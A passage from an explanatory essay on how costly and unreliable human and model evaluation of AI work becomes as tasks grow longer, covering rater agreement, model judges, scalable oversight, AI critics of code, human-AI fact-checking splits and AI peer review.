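| Two summaries | 2 minutes | $16 | $0.53 | $5,300 |
| A recorded computer task | 15 minutes | $20 | $5 | $50,000 |
| Two pieces of professional work | 1 hour | $100 | $100 | $1 million |
| A 40-hour software project | 5.7 hours | $100 | $571 | $5.7 million |

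Comparing two pieces of professional work takes 900 times as long as comparing two clips and costs about 12,000 times as much, yet each choice still provides at most one bit of information. The extra time doesn't make the choice more reliable. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, about as often as Stiennon and colleagues' raters did on short summaries.

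These costs will probably keep rising. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an estimate that the length of task an agent can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person, has doubled about every seven months since 2019. If checking time grows in proportion, a fixed budget will buy about a tenth as many judgements after two years. Checking time may grow more slowly, especially for code, where automatic tests can do some of the work. But an agent's log is hard to skim. In one run from the same paper, an agent took 98 actions, and the only two that changed anything outside the system were renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person.

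*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a software company whose staff couldn't keep up with code reviews after it ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The share of code changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. These reviews weren't training data, but an AI developer short of human raters would also be tempted to automate the work.

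Model judges are cheap, but they also find long tasks hard to judge. Lù and colleagues paired recordings with slightly different instructions, so that a person could do every step well and still not do what the instructions asked. In one recording, the person drew a pentagon in a logo instead of the specified triangle, then coloured and exported it correctly. On the harder half of the tasks, the best judge, GPT-5.5, accepted 72% of the real successes and rejected 90% of the failures. If an agent succeeds at 30% of such tasks, about a quarter of the attempts this judge accepts will be failures. Lù and colleagues made the test difficult on purpose by choosing tasks that three other models often got wrong. On the easier tasks, GPT-5.5's average accuracy across successes and failures was 93%.

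### Helping the rater

In 2016, before anyone trained chatbots this way, Amodei, Olah and colleagues described the general problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and called it scalable oversight. The problem is how an agent can learn to do what people want when checking its work properly is too expensive to do often. One answer is to have a model do part of the checking, so that a person can check more work in the same time.

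*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) tested the effect of showing raters a model's criticisms of the answers they were judging. The raters found more flaws and gave lower ratings in about the same time. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but some were serious.

OpenAI then trained models to criticise code. In McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, these critics caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. They also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless. However, the critics sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

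Later results are less encouraging. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people difficult questions with answers from GPT-4 and told them the model was usually but not always right. Neither of the two kinds of help they tested gave an overall advantage, though reading arguments for both answers improved people's accuracy when GPT-4 was wrong. In a second study, people who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

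Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment with more encouraging results, in which people working with a model did better than either the model alone or people alone. They suspect that participants answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. That strategy stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question the rater can.

The best result so far comes from giving people only the cases where the model is least confident. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and a model check 1,918 factual sentences written by Google's Gemini. The model checked each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed. People took over the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower.

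| Who checked the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| Model | 87.7% |
| Model, with people on the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown the model's evidence | 91.3% |

At the speeds in the study, collecting five or six ratings per sentence would take about 420 hours for all the sentences but only about 100 for the 280 uncertain ones.

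When people saw the model's reasoning and verdict, they did better if the verdict was right but worse if it was wrong, because they trusted it too much. Showing them search results and quotations without the verdict helped when the verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

As the raters gained experience, the evidence stopped making them more accurate. In a later round, they were 82.7% accurate on the full set without help, and showing them everything, including the model's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Splitting the work between people and the model still helped. But Jain and colleagues could measure this only because careful human raters had already established which sentences were true, and because each took minutes rather than hours to check.

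Peer review of scientific papers is closer to the work that long-running agents do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature and related journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. But a panel of three AI reviewers made only 46.3% of the specific criticisms that a human panel made. AI reviewers also repeated each other far more than people did, so adding more of them brings in fewer new criticisms than adding more people.

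A correct criticism helps only if it changes the rating. The AAAI conference, a large annual meeting of AI researchers, added AI reviews to its 2026 selection process and surveyed the people involved. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful, but only 13.8% said one had changed their view of a paper. Some of the others may already have noticed the same problems.
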